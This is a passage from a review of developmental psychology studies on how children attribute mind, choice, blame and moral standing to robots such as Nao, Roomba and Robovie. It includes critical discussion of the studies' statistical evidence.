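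The children answered questions about what each device could feel, think and do, and about how people should treat it. Flanagan and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. Three clusters emerged:

- **Experience** covered hunger, pain, fear and similar feelings.
- **Mind** covered thinking, knowing good from bad, and choosing to move or talk.
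- **Moral treatment** covered whether it was wrong to hit the device or yell at it.

Children linked choice to different abilities in different devices. Those who said that Nao chose to move or talk also tended to say that it could think. For Roomba, choosing to move was more closely associated with feeling hunger and pain than with thinking, as if the children pictured something like a small animal. Overall, children attributed little mental ability to the devices. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 meant "a little bit", the average Mind score was 1.2 for Nao, 1.1 for Alexa and 0.7 for Roomba.

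Scores on all three clusters fell with age. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, found a similar decline in moral concern.

For the questions about freedom, the interviewer described a device doing something harmless that someone had programmed it to do. For example, someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and today it was cleaning the bedroom. The interviewer also described devices causing harm while they did their usual jobs. Roomba and Nao hurt someone's toe, and Alexa and Nao made someone cry. The percentages below combine all the ages:

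| What the device did | "On purpose" | "Could choose" to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless programmed action | Nao 69, Alexa 68, Roomba 72 | Nao 54, Alexa 58, Roomba 57 |
| Hurt someone's toe | Nao 7, Roomba 3 | Nao 82, Roomba 74 |
| Made someone cry | Nao 19, Alexa 24 | Nao 84, Alexa 79 |

With each additional year of age, the odds that a child would say the device could depart from its program fell by about 37% when the program was harmless, 26% when it hurt someone's toe, and 37% when it made someone cry. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that children begin to see programming as a limit on ordinary actions at around 8, but don't think it can also stop a device from avoiding harm until around 10. One seven-year-old, ahead of this trend, said of Roomba that "basically it has to move no matter what."

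Older children think people have more freedom, and machines less, than younger children do. A four-year-old may say that a person has to follow a rule and that a Roomba could choose to clean another room, while an eleven-year-old is likely to say that the person could break the rule and that the Roomba has no choice. The children were all interviewed at about the same time, so the study compares different ages and doesn't track how individual children changed. The researchers found no effect of experience with technology, but they measured it only by asking parents which kinds of device a child had used. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of research on newer systems, describes a similar age difference. Older children recognised disclaimers about what a chatbot can do, while the youngest, roughly those under 7, did not, though some of that gap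 could be due to reading ability.

### Why harm seems to bring more freedom

Children were much more likely to say that a device could have avoided harm than that it could have departed from a harmless program. The questions weren't equivalent, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that children think robots are freer when morality is involved. In the harmless story, the interviewer stressed that someone had programmed the device to do one thing only. In the harmful stories, the device caused harm, such as a hurt toe, while doing its ordinary job, and nobody had programmed it to cause that harm.

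The children's answers about purpose suggest another reason for caution. At least 93% said that the device had hurt the toe by accident, yet most also said that it could have chosen not to. Adults who say "You could have avoided that" to someone who stepped on a foot in a crowd mean that he could have looked where he was going, not that he decided to step on it. If the children meant something similar, they were crediting Roomba with the ability to be more careful, which is very different from the ability to refuse a command. Some of the youngest may only have meant that Roomba shouldn't have hurt anyone.

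The phrase "on purpose" is also ambiguous. Older children were more likely than younger ones to say that a device did a harmless programmed action on purpose, although they were less likely to think it could have done anything else. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the older children took "on purpose" to mean "by design". For example, a Roomba cleans the bedroom on purpose in the sense that someone designed it to clean.

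Even so, the interviews help explain the earlier split over the playmate's feelings. Flanagan and colleagues had left open whether children doubted that the robot could avoid upsetting someone or that it would try to. In the later interviews, most children under 10 thought that a device could avoid harm. If the two groups of children thought alike, those who expected Robovie to carry on with the science game probably doubted its concern for the playmate more than its abilities. However, the studies used different stories, and children judged what the robot *would* do in one and what it *could* do in the other.

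Flanagan and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for age, children who gave a device a higher Mind score were somewhat more likely to say that it could have chosen not to cause harm. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.29, so many children must have credited a device with much thought but little choice, or the reverse.

### Seeing who controls the robot

Unlike a program, a person pressing a button is a form of control that children can see. Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, ran a live experiment with 66 children aged 4 and 5. Sparky, a metal robot on wheels with a head and eyes, rolled up to a red ball and a green ball in turn and hit them. Half the children saw Sparky do this with no sign of a controller. The other half were told that a red button would make Sparky hit the red ball and a green button the green one,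 and saw the experimenter press a button before each move. The buttons were fake, and in both groups a second experimenter hidden in the next room operated Sparky, so the robot's movements were the same.

The children then answered questions about whether Sparky could see them, think, remember them and count to five. They said yes to 59% of these questions when Sparky seemed autonomous and to 40% when someone seemed to control it. The difference was reliable for seeing and remembering. Their answers about whether Sparky was alive, got hungry or had a mother didn't change reliably, and neither did their overall answers about its mechanical features. The children apparently changed their view of Sparky's mind but not of what sort of object it was.

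Not all the children understood who was in control, though. When the experimenter asked whether Sparky moved by himself or something else made him move, 28 of the 32 five-year-olds gave the answer that matched the demonstration, but only 18 of the 34 four-year-olds did. Somanader and colleagues adjusted their analysis for this, but about half the four-year-olds may not have held the belief that the demonstration was supposed to give them.

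In a related experiment by Chernyak and Gary (2016), children aged 5 and 7 thought a robot dog had more feeling when nobody was steering it. According to Flanagan and Kushnir, the children who saw it move by itself were also more likely to say that people shouldn't harm it. A visible controller may also affect blame. In the experiments with the tower-destroying robot, reported in *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, signs of autonomy increased blame indirectly, by leading children to attribute more intentions to the robot.

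The type of control may matter less to how much children enjoy a robot. In *The effect of a semi autonomous robot on children* (2016), 14 children played with a robot that sometimes acted autonomously and sometimes under remote control, and found both versions equally engaging. The sample is very small, and children who can't see an operator have little reason to prefer one version.

Together, the live experiments make it plausible that children see a robot as more capable of choosing when it seems to act by itself, but they don't show this directly. Somanader and colleagues asked about seeing, thinking, remembering and counting, and a child might believe that Sparky remembers her without believing that it could have left the balls alone.

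### From "it can choose" to "it may refuse"

None of these experiments included an order that the robot could accept or reject. The closest was the button in the Sparky experiment. The experimenter said that pressing the red button would make Sparky hit the red ball, then pressed it, and Sparky hit the ball. Some children may have thought Sparky was following an instruction, while others may have thought it was a machine responding to a switch. Nobody asked them whether Sparky could have stayed where it was.

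Programming resembles an order too, because it comes from a person and concerns what the robot should do. In the 2023 study, the interviewer told children who were confused by the word "programmed" that it means someone made the device to do something. Of the 16 children who heard this, 13 said that a device could go against its program, compared with about half of the others. The explanation may have made programming sound more like a request, but these children also hadn't understood the word at first, so the figure is hard to interpret. Programming still differs from an order given in person, because no one is standing in front of the robot expecting it to obey.

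A child who clearly believes that a robot can refuse an order may still think it shouldn't, just as most children think people usually shouldn't lie even though they can. The children in Pu and colleagues' design session expected a robot learner to defer to them, but a child could hold that view while thinking the robot was able to do something else. With human characters, children judge whether disobedience is acceptable largely by what the order is. Nearly all of Gingo's participants approved of disobeying an order to kick someone, and few approved of disobeying one to wear a hat and gloves, although a child is equally able to refuse either.

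The inference is just as unsafe in the other direction. A ten-year-old who says the tower robot has no choice may still think it *ought* to leave the blocks alone, in the sense that a car's brakes ought to work, and may want its makers to build it that way. She would then approve if the robot didn't carry out the order, but she would credit its makers. A five-year-old might credit the robot. If researchers asked only whether the robot had done the right thing, both children would say yes.

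## Experiments on robots that break rules or cause harm

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which children judge a robot that obeys an order against one that refuses it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) comes closer, but its participants were adults. They read about a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a load above its rated capacity, then rated a robot that complies against robots that refuse.

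The closest evidence about children comes from experiments in which a robot causes harm or breaks a rule when no one has given it an order. These experiments can show whether children blame a robot more or less than a person, and how they divide blame between a robot and whoever controls it, but not how an order would change those judgments.

### The robot that punched a tower

For the dissertation *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, Gabriel Lopez-Mobilia had a Nao robot, introduced as Robbie, destroy a block tower in front of 34 five-year-olds and 33 seven-year-olds in Texas. When the children first met Robbie, it stood up, stretched, walked toward them, waved and sat down. For half the children, an adult held a controller connected to the robot by a green cable and took credit for each movement ("I'm making Robbie stand up"). For the other half, there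 was no controller, and the same adult only remarked that Robbie was standing up.

After answering some questions in another room, the children came back and saw a tower of colorful blocks. An experimenter explained that a girl or boy had built it earlier that day and wanted to show it to friends. Robbie got up, walked over, paused, and knocked the tower down with a punch.

The children then returned to the interview room, where the doors stayed shut so they could speak freely. They rated how much it was Robbie's fault, whether Robbie was bad and whether it should get in trouble, and answered the same questions about the adult. Lopez-Mobilia averaged the three answers into a score for moral accountability. The children also rated whether Robbie had knocked the tower down on purpose. All ratings ran from 0 ("no, not at all") to 3 ("yes, a lot").

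| Average rating | Robbie seemed to act alone | Adult seemed to control Robbie |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie did it on purpose | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Robbie's accountability | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| The adult's accountability | 0.35 | 1.68 |

The two groups thought the destruction was equally bad. Children who saw no controller were more inclined to say that Robbie had meant to do it, although this comparison includes answers from only 49 of the 67 children. They blamed Robbie only 0.15 points more than the other group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 points in the opposite direction to 0.6 points in the expected one.

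The cable greatly affected how much the children blamed the adult, so they evidently understood what it was for, but they didn't blame Robbie much less because of it. When the adult held the controller, 27 of 34 children (79%) considered both the robot and the adult at least partly accountable, compared with 9 of 33 (27%) when Robbie seemed to act alone.

Children may have blamed Robbie even when an adult was steering him because "fault" can simply mean cause, and it was Robbie's fist that hit the blocks. The adult's script may also have left some doubt about who controlled the punch. Early in the study, the adult sometimes announced, "I'm making Robbie knock over the tower." Lopez-Mobilia then dropped the line, so most children in the cable condition heard the adult claim control of the standing and walking but not the punch. There is no record of which children heard the line, so nobody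 can check whether it changed their answers. Several children also seemed reluctant to criticise an adult they didn't know, which would have lowered the adult's score.

Some children may also have thought that a person doesn't control a robot all the time. One seven-year-old boy said that a computer controls Robbie and a person controls the computer, "but if he ever has free time it's controlled by him."

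Among the children who saw the cable, those who thought Robbie could think blamed the adult less, and their ratings of Robbie's thinking accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that blame. If the same holds for spoken orders, children may blame a person less for telling a clever-seeming robot to do harm than for using a simple machine to do it. But this is a correlation among 34 children, and the adult used a controller instead of telling Robbie what to do. A spoken order could shift blame toward the adult by making the adult's wishes explicit, or toward the robot by giving it a chance to refuse.

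Boys and girls differed in a way Lopez-Mobilia hadn't predicted. Boys thought the destruction was more Robbie's fault when it acted alone (2.53) than when the adult controlled it (1.65). Girls' ratings went the other way (1.79 and 2.41), but that difference wasn't reliable. Each average comes from fewer than 20 children, so there is little reason to rely on these results unless another study repeats them.

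### From autonomy to intention to blame

Although the two groups blamed Robbie about equally, Lopez-Mobilia used a mediation analysis to argue that apparent autonomy increased blame indirectly, by making the robot seem capable of intentions. The children rated whether Robbie "can do things on purpose" before and after the tower fell, and the average of the two ratings was 0.62 points higher in the group that saw no controller. Across all the children, each additional point on this average went with about 0.21 more points of accountability. Multiplying these two figures gives an indirect effect of 0.13 points. Lopez-Mobilia bootstrapped the effect, recalculating it in 1,000 random resamples of the data. The 95% interval ran from 0.003 to 0.381, so it only just excluded zero.

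The total effect of autonomy on blame was only 0.15 points on a three-point scale, and it isn't reliably different from zero. The dissertation describes the mediation as large because the indirect path accounts for 0.13 of those 0.15 points, or about 87%. Its general discussion overstates the result by concluding that signs of autonomy make children hold a robot more accountable. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that autonomy made the robot seem more capable of acting on purpose, and that children who thought it capable of this tended to blame it somewhat more.

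The direction of the second step is also uncertain. Half of each child's rating of Robbie's ability came after the tower had fallen and the child had answered the questions about blame. A child who had just decided Robbie was bad might well therefore conclude that it can do things on purpose. Among children who saw Robbie act alone, this rating rose after the punch, from 1.18 to 1.85, while their ratings of its thoughts and feelings stayed about the same.

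Lopez-Mobilia's follow-up experiment partly solves this problem. It tested 44 other children of the same ages, this time without a cable or a second adult. The interviewer secretly triggered Robbie's movements with a device behind a clipboard. The children then watched a recording of the robot destroying the tower, which they believed was live video from the next room. Children who had said before the video that Robbie could do things on purpose were more likely to say afterward that the destruction was its fault and that it had been bad. Their earlier ratings accounted for about 16% of the variation in each answer, but did not reliably predict whether they wanted to punish Robbie. Because the children rated Robbie's abilities before the video, they couldn't have based those ratings on a wish to blame it for the tower. However, the children who believed Robbie could act on purpose may have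 differed from the others in other ways, because the experiment didn't assign that belief at random.

Children in the follow-up also answered questions about 15 other mental abilities, and their answers about "doing things on purpose" stood apart from those about planning, remembering and thinking. Children can apparently consider a robot clever without thinking it can act on purpose. Lopez-Mobilia suggests the phrase may have a moral meaning for children, as when a parent asks, "Did you do that on purpose?" If so, the link between this answer and blame is less surprising, because both questions are partly about whether Robbie was naughty.

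### Older children judged Robbie more harshly

Children who credit a robot with more of a mind don't always blame it more. In the cable experiment, five-year-olds credited Robbie with about twice as much mental life as seven-year-olds did (1.64 against 0.84, averaged over intentions, thoughts, emotions and sensations), but the seven-year-olds were more likely to call it bad (1.76 against 1.15). The five-year-olds were much more willing to say that Robbie had knocked the tower over by accident (2.30 against 1.23). Accountability also rose with age in the follow-up.

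Lopez-Mobilia thinks the younger children recognised Robbie's part in the destruction but were more forgiving. They may also have found it hard to believe that a friendly robot that had just waved at them would do such a thing deliberately. Neither explanation fits well with a simple rule that children blame a robot in proportion to the mind they see in it. The age pattern also complicates the results on choice, because older children are less likely to think a device could have acted otherwise. An older child may call a robot bad the way people call a dog bad, without a firm view on whether it had a choice.

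Adults can blame robots too. According to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, about 65% of 40 college students held a Robovie at least somewhat accountable for lying about their score in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. The children in Texas sometimes looked for a person responsible for the robot's actions, even when no one was in sight. In the follow-up, one seven-year-old girl suspected that somebody had been "messing with the controls" and split the blame equally between Robbie and this person.

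### Stealing and refusing to share

The dissertation had no human culprit who did what Robbie did, so it can't show whether the children would have judged a person more harshly. *Moral evaluation of Human and Robot interactions in Japanese preschoolers* (Manzi, Di Dio and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison with the "happy victimizer" task, in which a child hears or watches a story about someone doing wrong, such as stealing candy, and then says whether the act was right and how the culprit feels. Many preschoolers say stealing is wrong but expect the thief to be happy, so the task distinguishes knowing a moral rule from expecting someone to feel bad about breaking it.

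Forty-two five-year-olds at a childcare center in Kyoto Prefecture watched videos in two sessions a week apart. The culprit was a child in one session and a Robovie robot in the other. In one story, the victim puts a box of biscuits on a table and sits down to read facing away from it. The culprit slips in, checks that the victim isn't turning around, and steals the box. In the other story, the culprit is drawing, with plenty of markers on the table, and says "No" when the victim asks to borrow one.

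When Robovie is the culprit in the second story, it refuses a child's request. This is the closest the experiments come to a disobedient robot, but it isn't very close, because the child asks as an equal, with no authority over the robot, and the refusal itself is the wrongdoing. Children who dislike the refusal may object to its selfishness rather than to a robot saying no. The same children might be pleased if Robovie refused to break someone's markers.

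After each story, the children said whether the act was right, how the culprit felt, how they would feel if they had done it, and whether the culprit was good or bad. Manzi and colleagues report that the children thought a culprit who wouldn't share felt better than one who stole, whether it was a child or a robot, and that they judged the robot meaner than the child in both stories. The researchers suggest that five-year-olds may see a robot as a perfect machine, which shouldn't have the human weakness of breaking rules.

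That would matter a great deal for judgments of disobedience, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant at the 5% level, but the test result printed beside it, F(1,16) = 2.70, corresponds to a p-value of about 12%. The 16 also suggests that only about 17 of the 42 children were included in the analysis. F(1,16) may be a misprint, since four questions and 17 children would normally give F(3,48), but even then the result would fall just short of significance.

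The paper is also inconsistent about who the victims in the videos were. In its description of the stories, the child and the robot swap roles, so Robovie wrongs a child in one version and the child wrongs Robovie in the other. If so, the victim changed along with the culprit, and children might call the robot meaner because its victim was a child, who would miss the biscuits more than a robot would. The results section instead describes a child wronging another child, which would remove this problem.

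After the videos, the children also played a "dictator game", in which each received ten stickers and decided in private how many to give to an unknown child. They gave away 4.5 on average after seeing a child do wrong and 4.7 after seeing the robot do it, and close to half split the stickers evenly in both cases. Their opinion of the wrongdoer didn't predict how generous they were. Watching a robot misbehave, at least in a short video, doesn't seem to have made them more selfish than watching a child misbehave.

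*Cross-cultural moral judgments and emotions in preschoolers* (Manzi, Peretti and colleagues, 2025), by the same seven researchers and two others, compared five-year-olds in Italy and Japan. As in the earlier study, the children saw a child or a robot steal or refuse to share. Children in neither country reliably distinguished between the child and the robot when judging the act or attributing emotions. Culture made more of a difference, with Italian children attributing fewer negative emotions to the culprit than Japanese children did, especially when the culprit wouldn't share. This gap narrowed when the children imagined having done the same thing themselves.

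The 2020 paper reports that Japanese five-year-olds judged the robot more harshly, while the 2025 paper reports no reliable difference. The later result is more reliable because of the problems with the earlier statistics. It leaves little support for the idea that preschoolers expect robots to be morally perfect. It doesn't prove that children judge the two alike, though, because a modest difference may not reach statistical significance.

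Researchers in Milan later gave children aged 4 to 6 another version of the happy victimizer task and also found no difference between human and robot culprits. In a related experiment, children aged 4 to 8 judged white lies involving either a person or a robot called QT. Older children judged the lies more favorably, and whether the partner was a person or a robot made no reliable difference.

### Good and bad robots in the path of a car

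Zeng and colleagues asked whether a robot's past behavior affects how much children think it deserves to be saved, whereas the children in Kyoto and Texas judged a robot for something it had just done. In one experiment, 36 kindergarteners in Changsha, China (average age 5.7) saw pictures of people and robots whose colors showed how they had behaved. "Compliant" characters waited in line, offered someone a seat or put trash in the bin, while "transgressive" ones cut in line or made a mess. Nobody had given the characters orders, so "compliant" here means polite rather than obedient.

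In a parallel experiment, 38 other children, with an average age of 5.9, learned about "moral" characters who protected people and "immoral" ones who hurt people, for example by throwing things at them. Both groups then saw 32 scenes in which a vehicle was heading toward one or more characters on the main road. The child could press a switch to send it down a side road, where it would hit someone else. Each scene had only humans or only robots, so the children never had to choose between the two. After each choice, they gave a rating from 1 ("completely inappropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

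In the table, "good" means compliant in the social-rules experiment and moral in the harm experiment, and "bad" means transgressive and immoral, respectively. Each cell gives the figure for humans, then for robots.

| Saved / hit instead | Social rules: pressed the switch | Social rules: rating | Harm: pressed the switch | Harm: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good / good | 99% / 97% | 5.76 / 5.85 | 98% / 97% | 5.80 / 5.92 |
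| Good / bad | 99% / 99% | 6.20 / 6.13 | 100% / 100% | 6.59 / 6.72 |
| Bad / good | 3% / 1% | 1.94 / 1.81 | 1% / 1% | 1.39 / 1.26 |
| Bad / bad | 32% / 26% | 2.84 / 2.65 | 27% / 18% | 2.78 / 2.28 |

Past behavior mattered far more than whether the characters were human. The children almost always saved good characters and almost never sacrificed them to save bad ones, even when five bad characters were on the main road and only one good character was on the side road. Adults would probably be more reluctant to sacrifice five people over an offense as minor as cutting in line.

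The scenes with two good characters had one on each road, so pressing the switch saved no more lives than leaving it alone. The children still chose to press it at least 97% of the time, which suggests that they weren't weighing one life against another. They may have looked mainly at the character in front of the car and asked whether that one deserved rescue. The procedure encouraged this, because the children had mainly learned which characters were good and which were bad, and only children who could tell them apart went on to the dilemmas.

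### Whether being human made a difference

In both experiments, the children pressed the switch slightly more often for humans than for robots, by about 2.5 percentage points averaged over the four kinds of scene. Zeng and colleagues first tested this gap with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each child's answers across conditions, and found it significant in both experiments. In the harm experiment, the gap seemed to appear mainly when bad characters were involved.

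Zeng and colleagues then ran a second test, a linear mixed-effects model, which allowed each child a different general tendency to press the switch. Past behavior still had strong effects, but the differences between humans and robots were no longer reliable in either experiment. Most choices were so close to 0% or 100% that little variation was left to analyze, and when this happens the result can depend on a model's assumptions about random error. The researchers therefore treat the human advantage in choices as uncertain.

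The ratings give somewhat better evidence that children judge humans and robots differently. In the experiment on social rules, the children rated human and robot scenes about equally. In the harm experiment, they rated saving an immoral human as more appropriate than saving an immoral robot, both when the alternative was also immoral (2.78 against 2.28) and when it was moral (1.39 against 1.26). Their ratings for saving moral humans and moral robots did not reliably differ. Zeng and colleagues suggest that children keep some basic concern for people who have behaved badly, but think a robot deserves rescue mainly because it has behaved well.

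It isn't entirely clear what the children were rating. The paper says that they rated their own decision, but the ratings probably refer to saving the character on the main road, which is how Zeng and colleagues interpret them. When a good character stood on the side road and a bad one on the main road, nearly everyone left the switch alone, yet the average ratings were below 2. If the children were rating their own decisions, they thought they had made terrible choices.

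The human advantage was reliable for harm and not for social rules, but that doesn't establish that the two experiments differ. When Zeng and colleagues compared them directly, the difference fell short of significance (p = 0.082), and they call the contrast suggestive. They also didn't ask the children whether robots can suffer or be repaired. A child who thinks a mechanic can fix a crushed robot has a good reason to save the human, even without thinking that the robot matters less in itself.

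If the pattern is real, a reputation for bad behavior would reduce children's concern for a robot more than their concern for a person. It could then matter whether children count refusing an order as bad behavior. A five-year-old might think a robot is naughty for refusing to stand in line but not for refusing to hit a classmate.

### When the robot makes the decision

In the Changsha study, children decided what should happen to robots standing in the road. Researchers in Milan gave adolescents aged 14 to 18 a version of the trolley dilemma. In the usual dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Milan version, either a human or a Nao robot made the decision, and the possible victims could include robots.

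The teenagers generally judged the human and robot decision-makers alike. They assigned more blame and recommended greater punishment when the decision-maker sacrificed a human to save five robots. When they chose for themselves, they mostly preferred to save the larger number, but not if that meant sacrificing a human for robots. Who got hurt evidently mattered more to them than who made the decision. This is another reason to wonder whether the Japanese children called Robovie meaner because it had wronged a child.

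If teenagers judge an obedient robot by what it was ordered to do, as Gingo's participants did with human characters, they might condemn a robot that followed an order to sacrifice a person and approve of one that refused. But the robot in the Milan dilemma decided on its own. If it had been following orders, some teenagers might have excused it, as people sometimes excuse humans who follow orders, or they might have blamed whoever gave the order as well, as the children in Texas blamed the adult with the controller.

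## Experiments on whether a robot can be wronged

An adult might give the tower robot an order that would harm the robot itself, such as to walk down stairs it can't manage or to stand still while children kick it. Children who think a robot has moral standing may also think it has reason to refuse an order for its own sake. Those who think it has none might still approve of a refusal, but only for the sake of someone else, such as the child who built the tower or the owner who paid for the robot.

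Moral standing doesn't automatically give something the right to disobey, but it affects which orders seem unfair. In the closet study, about half the children objected to Robovie's treatment, after Robovie had told them what was wrong with how it was being treated. Other researchers have asked about robots that don't complain about how they are treated.

### A boy, a robot and a toy bear

Reinecke and colleagues told 116 children aged 4 to 13 two short stories about a character called Drew. One group heard that Drew was a boy, another that he was a robot, and the rest that he was a toy bear. In one story a boy pushed Drew to the ground, and in the other a boy called him a mean name. The children said how much this hurt Drew and whether the culprit should get in trouble. They also rated Drew's agency (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and his experience (anger, fear, hunger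 and happiness). The researchers then asked 156 American adults the same questions online. All answers were on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

| Average rating | Children: boy / robot / bear | Adults: boy / robot / bear |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 / 2.19 / 0.90 | 2.49 / 1.79 / 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 / 1.75 / 1.25 | 2.63 / 0.34 / 0.29 |
| How much it hurt Drew | 2.78 / 2.40 / 2.04 | 2.27 / 0.76 / 0.86 |

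The children credited the robot with about as much agency as the boy, but with less capacity for experience. They wanted nearly the same punishment for mistreating either one (2.58 for the boy, 2.43 for the robot) and clearly less for mistreating the bear (1.56). Adults also thought the robot could plan and remember to some extent, but they thought it could feel hardly more than the bear and that the push or insult hurt it no more than it hurt the bear.

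These results don't establish that children think a robot suffers as much as a boy. The difference between the robot and the boy on the question about hurt only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and each group had only about 40 children. The children also gave the toy bear a surprisingly high score of 2.04. When Reinecke and colleagues counted only whether children answered yes or no, the three versions of Drew didn't reliably differ on hurt or on punishment. Some children may have been judging how nasty the act sounded, whoever the victim was.

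### Concern falls with age

The next experiment tested children's views of right and wrong more directly, because a person can believe that something suffers without caring. Each of 148 children aged 5 to 10 heard about all three versions of Drew and said whether it was okay to treat him that way. Overall, they thought mistreating the robot was slightly more acceptable than mistreating the boy. The difference between the boy and the bear was nearly four times as large.

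Older children distinguished more sharply between the robot and the boy, both in what they thought was okay and in the punishment they wanted. They were also less likely to believe that the robot could control itself or tell right from wrong, and belief that it could feel hunger and fear declined even faster with age.

Reinecke and colleagues then tested whether children would give something up for a robot. In their last experiment, 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens and could exchange the ones they kept for a prize. They decided how many to give to a boy, and did the same for a robot, a toy bear and a rock. The boy and the robot each got more than the rock, but no other differences were reliable. The researchers had predicted that the boy would get the most and the robot the next most. As in the judgments, older children favored the boy over everything else more strongly than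 younger children did.

Some children gave tokens even to the rock, so a gift to the robot isn't clear evidence of moral concern. Children may also have wanted to look generous because the experimenter was watching. Reinecke and colleagues included the game partly to find out whether young children were only pretending when they talked about a robot's feelings, and they concede that it didn't fully answer that question.

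Other studies also find less concern among older participants, though the age of the drop varies. Shen (2015) reviews two of them. In one, 86% of answers from children aged 7 to 9 favored treating the robot dog AIBO well, compared with 76% at 10 to 12 and 64% at 13 to 15. In Severson's study of the robot dinosaur Pleo, 42% of seven-year-olds and 52% of ten-year-olds thought people had a moral obligation not to hit it, but only 12% of adults did. The seven- and ten-year-olds didn't reliably differ, so the decline between ages 5 and 10 in Reinecke's experiments may depend on the robot or the questions.

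A 2019 study by Sommer and colleagues covered a wider range of victims, asking children aged 4 to 10 about living things, robots and ordinary objects. According to Flanagan and colleagues, the children thought it wrong to harm a robot but worse to harm a living creature, and younger children gave robots more moral consideration than older ones did. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) add in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* that Sommer's participants thought it equally wrong to hurt a dog and a child, but worse to give away a child than a dog.

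Wilks and colleagues' own experiment suggests that children's declining concern for robots may be part of a broader change in which they come to rank humans above everything else. They asked 207 children aged 5 to 9 which of two sinking boats to save. Given a choice between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while almost all adults saved the person.

### Do beliefs about feelings cause the concern?

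Belief in a robot's feelings and concern for its treatment decline together, but Reinecke's experiments can't show that one causes the other, because the researchers measured both in the same children and changed neither. In the experiment with 148 children, ratings of experience were about twice as strong as ratings of agency (0.24 against 0.13) at predicting how wrong children thought it was to mistreat a character. However, that analysis seems to have pooled the answers about the boy, the robot and the bear. Children who rate a boy above a toy bear on every question would produce a correlation like this, even if their ideas about feelings had no influence on their moral judgments.

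The token game provides a better test because the researchers adjusted for who was receiving the tokens. Even after that adjustment, children gave more tokens to a recipient if they thought it had more of a mind. But the link was weak and barely significant, and perceived agency predicted giving about as well as perceived experience did. The link might also reflect differences between children, since a generous or imaginative child might both attribute more of a mind to every recipient and give more tokens away.

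Causation could also run the other way. A child who feels sorry for Drew may decide afterward that he must have feelings. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* proposes that treating a robot kindly makes people see more of a mind in it. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, however, reports that harming a robot had conflicting effects on the mind people saw in it. Its participants doubted throughout that the robot could feel much pain.

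To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change children's beliefs about a robot's feelings and see whether their moral judgments also change. Chernyak and Gary's experiment with the robot dog came fairly close to this, but the dog's apparent independence could have increased children's concern without changing their beliefs about its feelings.

### A robot hit with a book

Shen's own experiment used a live event instead of a story. The 120 participants, half aged 8 to 9 and half aged 14 to 15, spent about eight minutes with a character called Momo. For half of each age group, Momo was a toy robot about 30 centimetres tall with an iPhone for a face. For the others, Momo was only the iPhone on a stand, with the same face, voice and program. Momo told a joke and returned a compliment. No hidden operator controlled it, and it often misunderstood what people said.

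An assistant then came in to fetch a book and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo had no answer and responded as if the assistant had asked its age. After five failed attempts, the assistant said, "This is frustrating!", hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed and reported that it had lost some data.

In the interview that followed, Shen used a strict test like the closet study's. To pass, participants had to think the act wrong even where it is customary and give a moral reason that concerned Momo itself, so "Its owner will be sad" didn't count. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share who said that hitting was not all right, and the second is the share who passed the full test. The last three rows come from the participants who met the robot.

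| Victim | Ages 8–9 | Ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Momo as a robot | 100% / 93% | 90% / 43% |
| Momo on a phone | 100% / 47% | 57% / 17% |
| A person | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| A pet | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| A basic phone | 70% / 3% | 47% / 0% |

Having a body made a large difference to the younger children, although the robot and the phone version used the same software. The effect on the teenagers is less certain because it depends on which reasons count. Shen accepted the bare statement that Momo has emotions as a reason, even when those emotions were said to come from its programming. Excluding such reasons lowers the share who passed for the robot to 77% of the younger group and 30% of the older group, and the teenagers' answers about the robot and the phone version no longer reliably differ.

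Teenagers who defended Momo often knew that its feelings were artificial but thought they mattered anyway. One 14-year-old argued that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad." This complicates the idea that concern fades because older children understand machines better. Shen also found no reliable link between participants' answers and their previous experience with phones, robots or computers.

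The teenagers' concern was limited, however. Shen asked whether scientists could test a new kind of medical imaging wave on Momo. Of the participants who had met the robot, 55% of the younger group said this would not be all right, but only one of the 30 teenagers did. Many of the teenagers who objected to someone hitting Momo out of frustration evidently thought that a useful purpose could justify the risk of harming it. They might also expect a robot to obey an order that would damage it, if obeying helped people.

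The assistant hit Momo for failing to respond properly, which makes this scene more relevant to disobedience than the others. But Momo had malfunctioned, and some participants excused it for that reason. Five of the 13 teenagers who passed the full test for the robot appealed to fairness, and one participant said hitting Momo was unfair because it "had trouble hearing." That excuse wouldn't apply to a robot that understood the question and refused to answer.

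### Concern for the robot or for someone's property

Children may object to hitting a robot because it belongs to someone and might break. Flanagan and colleagues' interviews about household devices give this explanation some support. The children rated Nao as having more feelings than Roomba (0.83 against 0.35 out of 3), but thought it about equally wrong to hit or yell at either (1.92 and 1.84). Many who denied that a device had feelings still said that mistreating it was at least "a little bit" not okay. One ten-year-old said that yelling might break the microphone sensors, while another said that the robot would feel really sad. Flanagan says in Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter than Roomba, But Say Both Deserve Kindness* that the team was still trying to find out which kind of reason explains children's answers.

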